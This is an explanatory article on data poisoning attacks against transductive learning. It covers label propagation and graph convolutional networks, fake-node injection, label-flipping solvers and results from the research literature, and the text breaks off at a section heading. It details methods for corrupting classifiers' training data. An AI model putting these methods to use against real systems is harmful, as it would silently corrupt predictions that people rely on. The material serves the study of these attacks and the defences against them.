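# Data poisoning attacks on transductive learning

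## What transductive learning and data poisoning are

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, removes or alters some of the data a machine-learning system learns from, before or during training, so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. In transductive learning, the test samples are available without their labels during training, and the only task is to infer those labels. An attacker can therefore poison a transductive system through the same samples it has to classify, which isn't possible when the test samples arrive only after training.

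The running example is a citation graph of a few thousand papers in an archive. Each paper is a node with a feature vector recording which words occur in it, and each citation is an edge between two nodes. Librarians have assigned topics to a few dozen of the papers, and the archive wants topics for the rest. A transductive method trains on the words of every paper, every citation, and the few known topics together. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) defines the condition as training that uses all the test samples, with their attributes and edges, but not their class labels.

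An inductive method would instead learn a rule from the existing papers and apply it to papers written later. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the difference as two objectives. For a graph with n nodes, m of them labelled, the transductive objective is to minimize errors on the n − m unlabelled nodes. The inductive objective is to minimize the expected error on new nodes, where the expectation is over all the ways the graph might grow after training.

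Vladimir Vapnik, who brought transduction into computer science in the 1990s, argued that a learner that only needs to label specific inputs should not first solve the more general problem of finding a rule for every possible input. A purely transductive method therefore produces no rule that can be applied to new inputs. When a new paper arrives, the archive has to run the method again, and the topics it inferred for older papers may change.

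"Semi-supervised learning", a term that often appears alongside these two, means learning from a few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled samples may or may not be the ones to classify, so a semi-supervised method can be transductive or inductive. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) gives label propagation, explained below, as a transductive example. Its inductive example is manifold regularisation, which adds a penalty to an ordinary supervised model when its predictions differ between similar samples. Some pipelines combine transductive and inductive steps. In *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020), label propagation first fills in the missing labels, and a random forest or a small neural network then trains on the true and inferred labels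 together. Poisoning the first step raised the error rate of the second, so an attack on a transductive step can also harm an inductive model.

It is unclear how common the transductive setting is in practice. The survey *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018) calls inductive learning the most realistic setting, and Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, describe inductive graph neural networks (GNNs) as the most popular kind, because social networks and similar graphs keep growing. Research on attacks, however, tends to use the transductive setting. As Gosch and colleagues point out, many common benchmark graphs were built for transductive learning, and much of the work on robustness adopted the setting along with the graphs.

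### Label propagation

Label propagation spreads the known labels along a similarity graph. It takes as input a weight S_ij for each pair of samples, with larger weights for more similar pairs. In a citation graph, the weight can be 1 for a citation and 0 otherwise. When the data are only feature vectors, Liu and colleagues build the graph with S_ij = exp(−γ‖x_i − x_j‖²), so the weight decreases with distance at a rate set by γ.

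With two topics, coded +1 and −1, the method holds the known labels fixed and picks values for the other samples that minimise

½ Σ_ij S_ij (y_i − y_j)²

The sum grows whenever two strongly connected samples have different values. At the minimum, each unlabelled value equals the weighted average of its neighbours' values, which Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, call the harmonic property. Solving all these averaging equations together gives a closed form:

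y_u = (D_uu − S_uu)⁻¹ S_ul y_l

The subscripts l and u stand for labelled and unlabelled samples, and D is the diagonal matrix of each sample's total edge weight. For each unlabelled sample, the product S_ul y_l adds up the labels of its labelled neighbours, weighted by edge weight. Multiplying by the inverse matrix spreads these sums among the unlabelled samples. The sign of each entry in the result is that sample's predicted class.

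Take four papers in a chain, a–u–v–b, with every edge of weight 1. The librarians have given paper a the topic +1 and paper b the topic −1, while u and v have no topic. Each of u and v has two edges, so D_uu has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, and S_uu holds the single edge between them. Then:

- D_uu − S_uu has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and its inverse has the rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3).
- S_ul y_l is (+1, −1), because u touches a and v touches b.
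- The product gives u = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and v = 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3.

So u gets the topic of a, and v gets the topic of b, each with some uncertainty. The averaging property holds because u's value, 1/3, is the mean of +1 and −1/3. Zhu and colleagues also interpret the solution as a random walk. A walk that starts at u and steps to a random neighbour until it reaches a labelled paper ends at a with probability 2/3 and at b with probability 1/3. The difference between these probabilities is u's value, 1/3.

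Unlabelled papers are as much a part of this calculation as labelled ones. Suppose we add a fifth paper, w, which has no topic label and cites a and v. Solving the averaging equations again gives u = w = 1/2 and v = 0. Paper v leaned towards b before and is now exactly tied, even though its text and the existing labels are unchanged.

### Graph convolutional networks

A graph convolutional network (GCN) mixes features along the edges where label propagation mixes labels, and it learns what to do with the mixture. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the two-layer version that much of the attack literature takes as its victim:

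Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₀ ) · W₁ )

Here X has one row of features per node. Â is the adjacency matrix (1 where an edge exists, 0 elsewhere) with an edge added from each node to itself and each entry then divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees. First, multiplying X by Â blends each paper's word vector with those of its neighbours. The learned matrix W₀ then turns the blend into hidden features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A second multiplication by Â blends again, so each paper's output depends on papers up to two citations away. W₁ produces one score per topic, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

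Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ to minimise

L = − Σ ln Z_v,c(v), summed over the labelled nodes v

where c(v) is the known class of v. The sum leaves out the unlabelled nodes for a plain reason: there is no known answer to compare their outputs with. The computation of Z leaves out nobody. To produce the output for one labelled paper, the network needs the features of that paper's neighbours and of their neighbours, and most of those have no label. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) makes this mixing of unlabelled with labelled features central to its account of why GCNs work. In the comparison reported there, a two-layer network without the graph reached 55.9% accuracy and a two-layer GCN 79.8%. The same mixing has a consequence for security. If someone changes the words of an unlabelled paper that lies within two citations of a labelled one,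 the loss changes, so the learned weights change, and the weights affect the predictions for every paper in the archive.

A GCN's learned weights, W₀ and W₁, can be reused on any graph whose nodes have the same kind of features, so whether a GCN is transductive depends on how people use it. According to Wu and colleagues, a user of a transductive GNN submits the identifier of a node that was in the training graph, while a user of an inductive GNN has to supply the node's features and as much of its neighbourhood as they know.

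### Poisoning and evasion

Attacks on classifiers usually fall into two classes, which Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) distinguish in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* by what the attacker can change. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or modifies training samples. In an evasion attack, the classifier is already trained and stays fixed, and the attacker crafts an input that it misclassifies, for instance by sticking pieces of tape on a stop sign.

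Poisoning is usually the harder of the two to compute, because the attacker has to work out how training will respond to the change. Zügner and Günnemann write this as a bilevel problem, an optimisation with a second optimisation inside it:

minimise L_atk( f_θ̂(Ĝ) ) over all Ĝ in Φ(G)

subject to θ̂ = the θ that minimises L_train( f_θ(Ĝ) )

The first line is the attacker's search through Φ(G), the set of altered graphs the attacker is allowed to produce from the original G. The second line is the victim's training, which takes the altered graph Ĝ and returns the parameters θ̂. L_atk is small when the attacker has succeeded. For an attack on a single node, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), which introduced the Nettack algorithm, measures success after retraining as the log-probability of the most probable wrong class minus that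 of the original class.

Two things make the problem hard for graphs. Testing a candidate Ĝ properly requires a full training run, and an edge is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot adjust it in small steps along a gradient. Attackers partly get round the first difficulty by training a surrogate model in place of the unknown victim. An attacker who wants to damage the whole test set also lacks the true test labels needed to measure the damage. Zügner and Günnemann substitute either the loss on the labelled nodes or the loss against pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions treated as true. Label propagation is easier to attack in this respect because its training has a closed form. Liu and colleagues insert the formula directly into the attacker's objective, which removes the inner optimisation, although the remaining problem can still be difficult to solve.

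The division between poisoning and evasion assumes that test data are not used in training, but in transductive learning they are. For example, a researcher who wants an archive to file her unlabelled paper under a different topic might add three references to it before the archive trains its GCN. This alters a test sample, as evasion does, but it also alters the training data, because the references become edges of the training graph and the learned weights depend on them. Zügner and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an attack on the test data in transductive learning is also an attack on the training data. They argued that evasion research's usual assumption of fixed model parameters is unrealistic here, because the victim has to train on the manipulated graph.

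Liu and colleagues classify the earlier attacks on GCNs as test-time attacks rather than poisoning because the attackers computed their changes against a fixed model, even in experiments where the victim trained afterwards. Whether the victim trains after the change seems a better criterion, because it determines whether the change can affect the model's parameters. By that criterion, the author with the three references is poisoning the data, however she chose them.

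In a pure evasion attack on a transductive model, the attacker alters the graph after training. Gosch and colleagues show that the defender can ignore the altered graph and predict from the clean copy used in training, which already contains every test node. Accuracy under attack then equals accuracy without attack, for any GNN and any attack. Nobody would deploy this defence where the graph really changes, because it would discard legitimate changes too, but a setting with legitimate changes is inductive anyway. The defence doesn't work against poisoning, because the stored copy would itself be poisoned, so poisoning is the threat worth studying for a strictly transductive model.

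### Kinds of attacker

Some attackers want to change the prediction for a single test node, while others want to lower accuracy over the whole test set. *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (2023) describes a goal between these two, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify the nodes of one chosen class. Researchers use the word "targeted" in different ways. Xu and colleagues use it for an attack that aims at a specific wrong label, while Zügner and Günnemann use it for an attack on a specific node, whatever wrong label results.

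Attackers also differ in what they can change:

- **Labels.** The attacker flips the known topics of some labelled papers.
- **Features.** The attacker changes the words of a paper. Where the victim computes the similarity graph from the features, this alters the edges too.
- **Edges.** The attacker adds or deletes citations between existing papers.
- **New samples.** The attacker leaves existing papers alone and adds fake ones.

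An attacker who adds fake nodes chooses their links to existing nodes, their links to each other, and their features. *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* denotes the two sets of links by the matrices B and C. Its attack also assumes that the fake nodes end up among the labelled training nodes, so it makes them resemble one existing class in the hope that a human annotator will assign them to that class. This is a stronger assumption than adding unlabelled nodes requires, since a transductive method uses those in training without anyone having to label them.

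On a graph, the location of the changes also matters. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker controls. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node, as when an author edits her own paper. In an influencer attack, the attacker controls only other nodes, as when a fraudster takes over several accounts to change the classification of an account he can't access. An influencer attack can still add or remove links between the attacker nodes and the target, because the formal constraint requires only that at least one end of every changed edge be an attacker node.

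The attacker's knowledge is harder to classify. The standard terms come from evasion attacks. Xu and colleagues describe a white-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture, parameters and gradients, and a black-box attacker as one who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. A poisoner acts before the final parameters exist, so the relevant knowledge is of the data, the learning algorithm and its settings. Zügner and Günnemann assume an attacker who sees the same data as the victim (all features, all edges and the known labels) but knows nothing about the victim's model. They also test a weaker attacker who sees only 30% of the nodes. Liu and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows settings such as γ, and whether the attacker knows the true test labels or has to estimate them.

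The budget limits the size of the attack. For label attacks, it is usually a maximum number of flipped labels. Zügner and colleagues require the total number of changed feature entries and edges to stay below Δ. They also require the attack to nearly preserve the distribution of node degrees, so that the altered graph does not stand out. A single budget for the whole graph can be much looser than it appears. On Cora-ML, one of the benchmark graphs described below, changing 5% of the edges means about 400 changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours. Gosch and colleagues object that an attacker can use such a budget to rewire entire neighbourhoods, so they also limit the changes at each node.

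The attacks covered here need no trigger, unlike backdoor attacks. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger, a pattern that the attacker planted during training. *Graph Backdoor* (2020) develops backdoor attacks for GNNs and extends them to the transductive setting.

### The benchmark graphs

Four small graphs recur in the experiments. Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks whose classes are topics. PolBlogs is a network of links between political blogs around the 2004 US election; it has two classes and no node features. The sizes below are from Zügner and Günnemann and count only the largest connected component, which is the largest set of nodes linked by paths of edges.

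| Graph | Classes | Nodes | Features per node | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 3 | 19,717 | 500 | 44,324 |
| Cora-ML | 7 | 2,810 | 2,879 | 7,981 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 2,110 | 3,703 | 3,757 |
| PolBlogs | 2 | 1,222 | none | 16,714 |

Results on "Cora" or "CiteSeer" are not always comparable across papers, because papers may use different graphs under the same or similar names. The Cora graph that Kipf and Welling used has 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges and 1,433 features, and is a different graph from Cora-ML. Their CiteSeer graph has 3,327 nodes because they did not reduce it to its largest connected component.

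The share of labelled nodes varies even more. Kipf and Welling trained with 20 labels per class, or 5.2% of the nodes on Cora, 3.6% on CiteSeer and 0.3% on PubMed. Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes. Zügner and colleagues labelled 20%, and used half of those to decide when to stop training the surrogate model. With 20 labels per class, the model has only 140 labelled papers on Cora from which to predict the topics of all the others, and only 60 on PubMed to do so for more than 19,000.

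## Why seeing the test samples during training can help an attacker

The argument that transductive learning makes poisoning easier has five premises:

1. The attacker knows the targets before training and can design the attack for them.
2. Unlabelled samples affect the trained model, so the attacker needs no control over labels.
3. Predictions depend on one another, so the attacker can change a target's prediction without altering the target.
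4. A small number of labels determines all the predictions.
5. The attacker can use a model's predictions in place of the hidden test labels.

Each premise holds for at least some transductive systems. Most also hold for some inductive systems, so it is hard to say how much of the risk comes from transduction itself.

### Knowing the target in advance

In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker sees the target test sample before choosing how to change the training data. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, asked when learning is still possible under such attacks. Their learner receives m labelled samples drawn independently from one distribution. The attacker sees all of them, along with one test sample and its true label, and can replace up to b of the training samples. The learner then trains without knowing which test sample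 the attacker is targeting. Gao and colleagues assume the realizable setting, in which some rule in the class the learner is trying to learn classifies every sample correctly.

If b grows more slowly than m, for example in proportion to √m, the learner can still reach any desired accuracy with enough samples. In one proof, the learner trains on a random subset of √(m/b) samples. The chance that this subset contains an altered sample is at most √(b/m). With a million samples, 100 of them altered, the subset has 100 samples and at least a 99% chance of containing no altered ones. This works only if the attacker cannot predict the random choice. A second proof works without this condition. In its simplest version, the learner splits the data into √(bm) groups, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. In the same example, there are 10,000 groups of 100 samples, and the attacker can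 affect at most 100 of the groups.

If b is a fixed fraction of m, however small, the attacker can succeed almost every time. Gao and colleagues prove this with samples on two circles of equal size, one directly above the other. Samples on the upper circle are positive and those on the lower circle are negative. The learner looks for a plane that separates the two classes and passes through the midpoint between the circles. The attacker picks a short arc around the target and the diametrically opposite arc on the other circle, then flips the labels on both. A tilted plane separates the altered samples perfectly, so a learner that fits them well enough misclassifies the target. If the two arcs hold 2% of the samples, the resulting model misclassifies only about 2% of fresh samples, but it almost always misclassifies the target because the attacker chose the arcs after seeing the target.

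*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) works out how much error is unavoidable when the attacker can replace a fixed fraction η of the samples. In the realizable setting, the lowest achievable error grows in proportion to η·d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class of rules can label in every possible combination. Richer classes are therefore more vulnerable, and doubling the altered fraction roughly doubles the error. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, so the result shows how the error grows but can't be used to estimate it for a particular system.

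For planes through a fixed point in three dimensions, d is 3, so a small η should mean a small error. This does not contradict the two-circle example, because Gao and colleagues' impossibility proof covers only learners whose error on clean data would shrink to zero with enough samples. Hanneke and colleagues' learner does not have this property. It takes a vote over models that are each trained on a separate group of about 1/(7η) samples, however much data there is. When η is 1%, each group has about 14 samples. Each model is mediocre, but 10,000 samples make about 700 groups, and the attacker can alter at most 100 of them.

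The attacker gains more when no available rule is perfect. Suppose a learner must predict the next toss of a fair coin from 10,000 earlier tosses. Without an attack, no learner can be right more than half the time on average. The number of heads usually falls within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss can usually make the opposite outcome the majority by altering about 100 tosses, or 1% of the data. A learner that predicts the majority outcome is then almost always wrong. Hanneke and colleagues prove more generally that the attacker can force any deterministic learner to have about twice the error of the best rule.

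Randomised learners do better. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smallest excess error a learner can guarantee, relative to the best rule, is about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's learner picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's error on the training data rises. When d is 1 and η is 1%, √(dη) is 10%, compared with 1% for the realizable rate η·d, ignoring constants. A learner can achieve the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random choices in advance.

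These theorems concern independent, labelled samples, so they do not apply directly to citation graphs or to attacks that add unlabelled data. They also concern inductive learners. In one of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, a loan applicant tampers with a bank's training data to get his own application approved. He knows what is in his application whether or not the bank trains on it. Transduction is more useful to an attacker who wants to lower accuracy over the whole test set, because the attacker can see every test sample instead of having to guess what the samples will look like.

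### Influence through unlabelled samples

The chain a–u–v–b shows how an attacker can change a prediction without controlling any label. Paper a has the topic +1, paper b has −1, and label propagation gives u the value 1/3 and v the value −1/3. Suppose the attacker wants u to get the topic −1, and adds an unlabelled fake paper w that cites u and b. By the averaging property, the values now satisfy:

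3u = 1 + v + w

2v = u − 1

2w = u − 1

The last two equations give v = w = (u − 1)/2. Substituting into the first gives 3u = u, so u = 0 and its topic is undecided. With a second fake paper linked in the same way, u has four neighbours:

4u = 1 + v + w₁ + w₂ = 1 + 3(u − 1)/2

The solution is u = −1/5, so u now gets the topic −1. With k fake papers, u = (1 − k)/(3 + k), which approaches −1 as k grows. In the random walk, each fake paper adds another route from u to b. The chance that the walk reaches a before b is 2/3 without fake papers, 1/2 with one and 2/5 with two.

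A classifier trained only on the words of a and b would give u the same topic before and after the attack, because the fake papers have no labels and it would not train on them. Label propagation does use the fake papers, and they pass the librarians' label for b on to u.

The attacker still has to choose the links well. A fake paper that cites only u takes u's value and changes nothing else in the chain. Similarly, *Curriculum Graph Poisoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that injecting a few nodes without edges, or changing a few edges at random, does not reduce a GNN's accuracy much.

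Some inductive systems, which can label new inputs, have the same weakness because they train on unlabelled data. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, attacked image classifiers that guess labels for unlabelled images during training and learn from those guesses. The attacker adds the target image to the unlabelled data, along with a series of blends between it and a correctly labelled image of another class. Training spreads the other class's label from one blend to the next until it reaches the target. The fake papers link u to b in much the same way.

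Transduction helps the attacker in two ways. Carlini's attacker has to put the target into the training data, while in a transductive system the target is already there. The operator of a purely transductive system also cannot leave a suspicious test sample out of training and still classify it. In either setting, people could review every unlabelled sample as a defence, but as Carlini points out, the cost would cancel the benefit of using unlabelled data.

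### Reaching a target through other samples

In the attack on u, the attacker added links to the target itself. Suppose that another paper, t, cites only u. Since u is t's only neighbour, t has the same value as u, which is 1/3 before the attack. Including t does not change the other values. When the attacker adds the two fake papers to u and b, the values of u and t both fall to −1/5. The topic assigned to t changes even though its text and citations stay the same.

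Influence through other samples has limits. If the attacker cannot add links to u and instead links each of k fake papers to both v and b, the value of u becomes 1/(3 + k). It falls to 1/4 with one fake paper and 1/5 with two, but it never becomes negative, because half of u's average comes from a, whose label is fixed. Even v = −1 would only bring u down to 0. An attacker who works through other samples is therefore more likely to succeed against a target with no labelled neighbours.

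*Graph Backdoor* notes that a node in a trained GNN influences only nodes within a fixed number of links. Poisoning can affect more distant nodes because it also changes the learned weights.

In citation graphs, the dependence between predictions comes mainly from the graph. Even an inductive GNN uses a newly written paper's neighbours to classify it, so an attacker can change the result by altering those neighbours. For data without natural links, such as a set of separate images, a supervised classifier would make each prediction separately, but label propagation connects the samples in a similarity graph, which makes the predictions depend on each other.

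### Few labels and many predictions

The closed form of label propagation shows how much each label matters. It multiplies the known labels by the matrix K = (D_uu − S_uu)⁻¹ S_ul, and each row of K holds the weights of all the labels in one prediction. In the original chain, the rows are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The weights are never negative, and each row adds up to 1 because if every labelled sample had the value +1, every prediction would be +1. With n_u unlabelled and n_l labelled samples, the weights across all predictions therefore add up to n_u, which is an average of n_u/n_l per label.

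On PubMed with 60 labels, that average is about 328. Liu and colleagues used an even larger ratio in a two-class task on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where 50 of the 50,000 samples had labels. The average label's influence there adds up to 999 whole predictions, and flipping two labels raised the error rate to about 50%, the same as random guessing.

Labels also differ greatly in how much they affect predictions, which the average does not show. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small cluster of unlabelled samples that lies close to one labelled sample and far from all the others. An attacker who flips that sample's label changes the predictions for the entire cluster. Flipping a label in a region with many other labels would have much less effect.

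Label scarcity is separate from transduction. A supervised classifier trained on the same 50 labels would also depend heavily on each one. If 90% of the samples in a transductive system had labels, the average weight would be only 1/9. The standard transductive benchmarks have few labels, so high error rates on them could come from label scarcity, transduction, or both.

### Predictions in place of the true labels

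An attacker on a transductive system lacks the test labels but may have all the test inputs. If the victim uses label propagation and the attacker knows its settings, the attacker can run the same computation and get the same predictions. In Liu and colleagues' attack, the attacker treats these predictions as the true labels and tries to move the victim's predictions as far from them as possible. When the attacker doesn't know the architecture of the victim's GNN, Liu, Zhao and colleagues take pseudo-labels from one surrogate model and measure the damage on another.

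The substitution works best when the victim is accurate, because flipping a wrong prediction can correct it. Suppose a two-class system is right about 80% of its test samples, and the attacker flips ten predictions without knowing which are right. On average, eight correct predictions become wrong and two wrong ones become correct, for a net gain of six errors. At 60% accuracy, the net gain would be two.

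Someone attacking an inductive system could use the same method with samples from a similar source. The attack would be optimised for those samples, but it would also have to work on the ones the victim later receives. Of the five premises, this one and the premise that the attacker knows all the targets seem to depend most on access to the actual test inputs.

### Costs for the attacker and advantages for the defender

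Solving the attacker's bilevel problem takes a lot of computation. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, note that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. Trying every option is also infeasible. Liu, Zhao and colleagues bound the number of ways to add Δ edges between |V| existing and |V_I| fake nodes by roughly (e·|V|·|V_I|/Δ)^Δ. For ten fake nodes and 50 edges on Cora-ML, the bound is about 10¹⁵⁹. But these obstacles apply to finding the best attack, and an attacker only needs one that works. On the chain, two fake papers with two links each are enough.

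The attacker also has to act before training. Liu, Zhao and colleagues argue that this is less of an obstacle in the transductive setting, because operators retrain often to include new nodes, and each retraining gives the attacker another opportunity. In a citation network, the attacker may be unable to edit the stored papers but can publish fake manuscripts before the next update. Frequent retraining also makes planning harder, since the graph may change before the victim trains, and repeated attempts may alert the victim's security staff. Liu, Zhao and colleagues therefore train an attack policy once and apply it to different graphs from the same distribution.

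The defender also sees the unlabelled data, which may outweigh some of the attacker's advantages. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) analyses test-time attacks in which the defender can retrain on the altered test inputs before classifying them. Such a defender does at least as well as an inductive one, since it can always ignore the test inputs. For some problems, every inductive method has a loss of nearly one half or more, while a transductive method brings the loss close to zero.

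The first part of that reasoning also applies to poisoning with unlabelled data. The archive could train on the labelled papers alone, without the citations, and be immune to fake unlabelled papers. A defender who sees the test samples need not be more vulnerable, but ignoring them lowers accuracy, as the earlier comparison of a GCN with a network without the graph showed.

The proof of a large gap is harder to extend to test-time attacks, because there the defender has clean training data. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) makes a related point about detection. Under evasion, the defender can notice heavy changes by comparing incoming data with the training graph, even using simple feature statistics. Under poisoning, the training graph itself may have been altered, and it is difficult to define what an unaltered graph should look like.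 An older trusted copy would help the defender, at least for the nodes it contains.

### Comparisons of the two settings

A search found no experiments that isolate the effect of transduction on poisoning. The closest is *EvA* (2025), which tests an evasion attack on graph edges and reports that it outperforms earlier attacks in both the transductive and inductive settings. *EvA* also calls the robustness seen in the transductive setting misleading, because of the clean-copy defence described earlier. For evasion, then, transduction can make a model look safer, the opposite of what the five premises predict for poisoning.

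Other studies cover both settings but also change the data or the task between them. *Graph Backdoor* uses a Bitcoin graph and a Facebook graph for its transductive experiments, and collections of molecules, fingerprints and software for most of its inductive ones. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) uses transductive learning to classify nodes and inductive learning to classify whole graphs. In Carlini's comparison, he needed to control 0.1% of the unlabelled data, while earlier attacks on supervised classifiers altered 1% of the labelled data. But the attacks and training methods also differed, and both kinds of classifier were inductive.

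Clean comparisons are lacking partly because of how the settings are defined. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* argues that an evasion attack on a graph is necessarily inductive, because transductive learning requires the same graph in training and testing, and the attacker changes it in between. Researchers who follow this convention study evasion in the inductive setting and poisoning in the transductive one, so a difference between their results could come from the type of attack or from the setting.

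Theory does not settle the question either. According to *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021), inductive and transductive learning differ little in statistical performance when there is no attacker. An inductive learner can classify a known test set, and a transductive learner can be adapted to new samples by using part of the training set as practice test samples. Under test-time attacks, this adaptation no longer works in general, but that result does not cover poisoning.

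A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train the same GNN on the same graph and labels under two conditions, withholding half of the unlabelled nodes from training in only one. They would use the same poisoning budget in both and compare the error on that half. To separate the premises, they could vary the number of labels and whether the attacker sees those nodes when planning the attack.

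## Flipping labels

A label-flipping attacker changes some of the known labels but leaves the samples and the graph alone. In the archive, the attacker could be a volunteer cataloguer who deliberately enters the wrong topic for a few papers. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) identify crowdsourcing as a likely way for attackers to introduce false labels. They add that wrong labels are harder to spot on a graph than on images, because nobody can check a node's label at a glance.

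Label propagation is the simplest target to analyse because its predictions, K y_l, are linear in the known labels y_l, where K is the matrix of label weights from the previous section. K depends only on the similarities between samples, so flipping labels doesn't change it. An attacker can compute K once and find the effect of any set of flips with a single multiplication.

### Changing numerical labels

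In a regression task, the labels are numbers and the attacker can change them by any amount. If the attacker adds a vector δ to the known labels, the predictions change by Kδ. Liu and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of δ to d_max. An attacker who doesn't know the true test values looks for the δ that makes Kδ as long as possible. This is d_max·v₁ or its negative, where v₁ is K's top right singular vector, the direction that K stretches the most.

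On the chain a–u–v–b, K has the rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Its singular values are 1, for changes that move both labels by the same amount, and 1/3, for changes that move them by opposite amounts. Raising both labels by 0.3 therefore raises both predictions by 0.3. Raising a's label by 0.3 and lowering b's by 0.3 is a change of the same length, but it moves each prediction by only 0.1 because the two changes partly cancel. Since K never has negative entries, an attacker can always achieve the worst case without moving any two labels in opposite directions.

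An attacker who knows the true test values can also push predictions further in the direction in which they are already wrong. The best attack then has no such simple formula, but Liu and colleagues prove that a gradient method with a suitable starting point still finds it, except in a special case that they expect to be rare in practice.

They tested the regression attack on cadata, a dataset of 8,000 samples with labels scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The vector of known labels had a length of about 37, yet a change of length 3 raised the typical prediction error (the root mean squared error) from 0.2 to 0.3. The attacker doesn't have to alter every label. With 1,000 labels on cadata, the error rose quickly with the first few labels changed and then levelled off.

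### Choosing which labels to flip

In a two-class task, the attacker can only flip labels between +1 and −1, at most c of them, and wants as many predictions as possible to have the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues describe this problem as NP-hard. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 labels to flip out of 1,000, so the attacker needs an approximate method.

Their greedy solver tries each label in turn, keeps the flip that raises the error the most, and repeats this until it has used the budget. For 30 flips among 1,000 labels, this takes about 30,000 trials. The solver fails when flips work only in combination. Suppose 100 unlabelled papers each cite the same three labelled papers, A, B and C, all with the topic +1, and have no other links, so each of the 100 has the value 1. Flipping A lowers the value to 1/3, which doesn't change any topic. Flipping A and B lowers it to −1/3, and all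 100 predictions become wrong. Suppose also that two other labelled papers, D and E, each determine the topic of one unlabelled paper. With a budget of two, the greedy solver flips D and E and causes only two errors, because flipping A, B or C alone adds none.

The probabilistic solver gives every label a probability of being flipped and adjusts all the probabilities together to raise the expected error. In the example, suppose A, B and C each have a flip probability of 1/2. The 100 papers are wrong whenever at least two of the three labels flip, which happens with probability 1/2. Raising A's flip probability to 1 increases that chance to 3/4 and adds 25 expected errors, while doing the same for D adds only half an error, so the solver would favour A.

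To adjust the probabilities by gradient descent, Liu and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve and each random flip with a continuous approximation. A penalty keeps the probabilities small. After the optimization, the attacker flips the c labels with the highest probabilities. The probabilistic solver did better than the greedy one at the larger budgets in tests on rcv1, a collection of news articles, with 1,000 labels and budgets of up to 29 flips.

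### How many flips it takes

Liu and colleagues report results for label propagation. The MNIST task is to distinguish images of the digits 1 and 7.

| Dataset | Known labels | Flips | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 50 | 2 | about 50% |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | not stated with the result | 3 | 50% |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1,000 | 5 | about 50% |
| rcv1 | 1,000 | about 30 | about 50% |

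In the experiment with three flips, accuracy was 98.46% before the attack. Flipping random labels, or the labels of the samples with the most or strongest connections, did much less damage than the attack. The figure for 50 labels comes from the abstract, which gives a training set size of 50,000, but the paper's list of datasets gives 26,014 images of the two digits. If the smaller number is right, each label influences about 519 predictions on average, not the 999 calculated earlier.

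More labels made the victim more robust on every dataset, which Liu and colleagues attribute to correct labels outweighing the wrong ones. But on MNIST, twenty times as many labels only raised the number of flips needed from two to five, so the share of labels the attacker had to flip fell from 4% to 0.5%.

Hiding the true test labels from the attacker hardly weakened the attack. When the attacker used label propagation's predictions instead, the greedy solver chose the same flips on both classification datasets, except in the single-flip case on rcv1. This is unsurprising on MNIST, where nearly all the predictions were correct. Hiding γ, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, also did little to weaken the attack. On cadata, an attacker who assumed one eighth of the true γ still raised the error to 0.218, compared with 0.223 for an attacker who knew it. Overestimating γ weakened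 the attack more than underestimating it.

One of Liu and colleagues' experiments bears on whether transduction helps the attacker. They trained a model with manifold regularisation on 500 labelled and 3,500 unlabelled samples from cadata, and kept another 4,000 samples out of training. The attack worked equally well on the unlabelled samples and the unseen ones, so access to the actual test inputs gave this attack no visible advantage. But their closed form for the attack is for a linear model, which would have only eight weights on cadata. Such a model can hardly go wrong on particular samples without going wrong on similar ones, so a more flexible model might give a different result.

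### Ranking labels by influence

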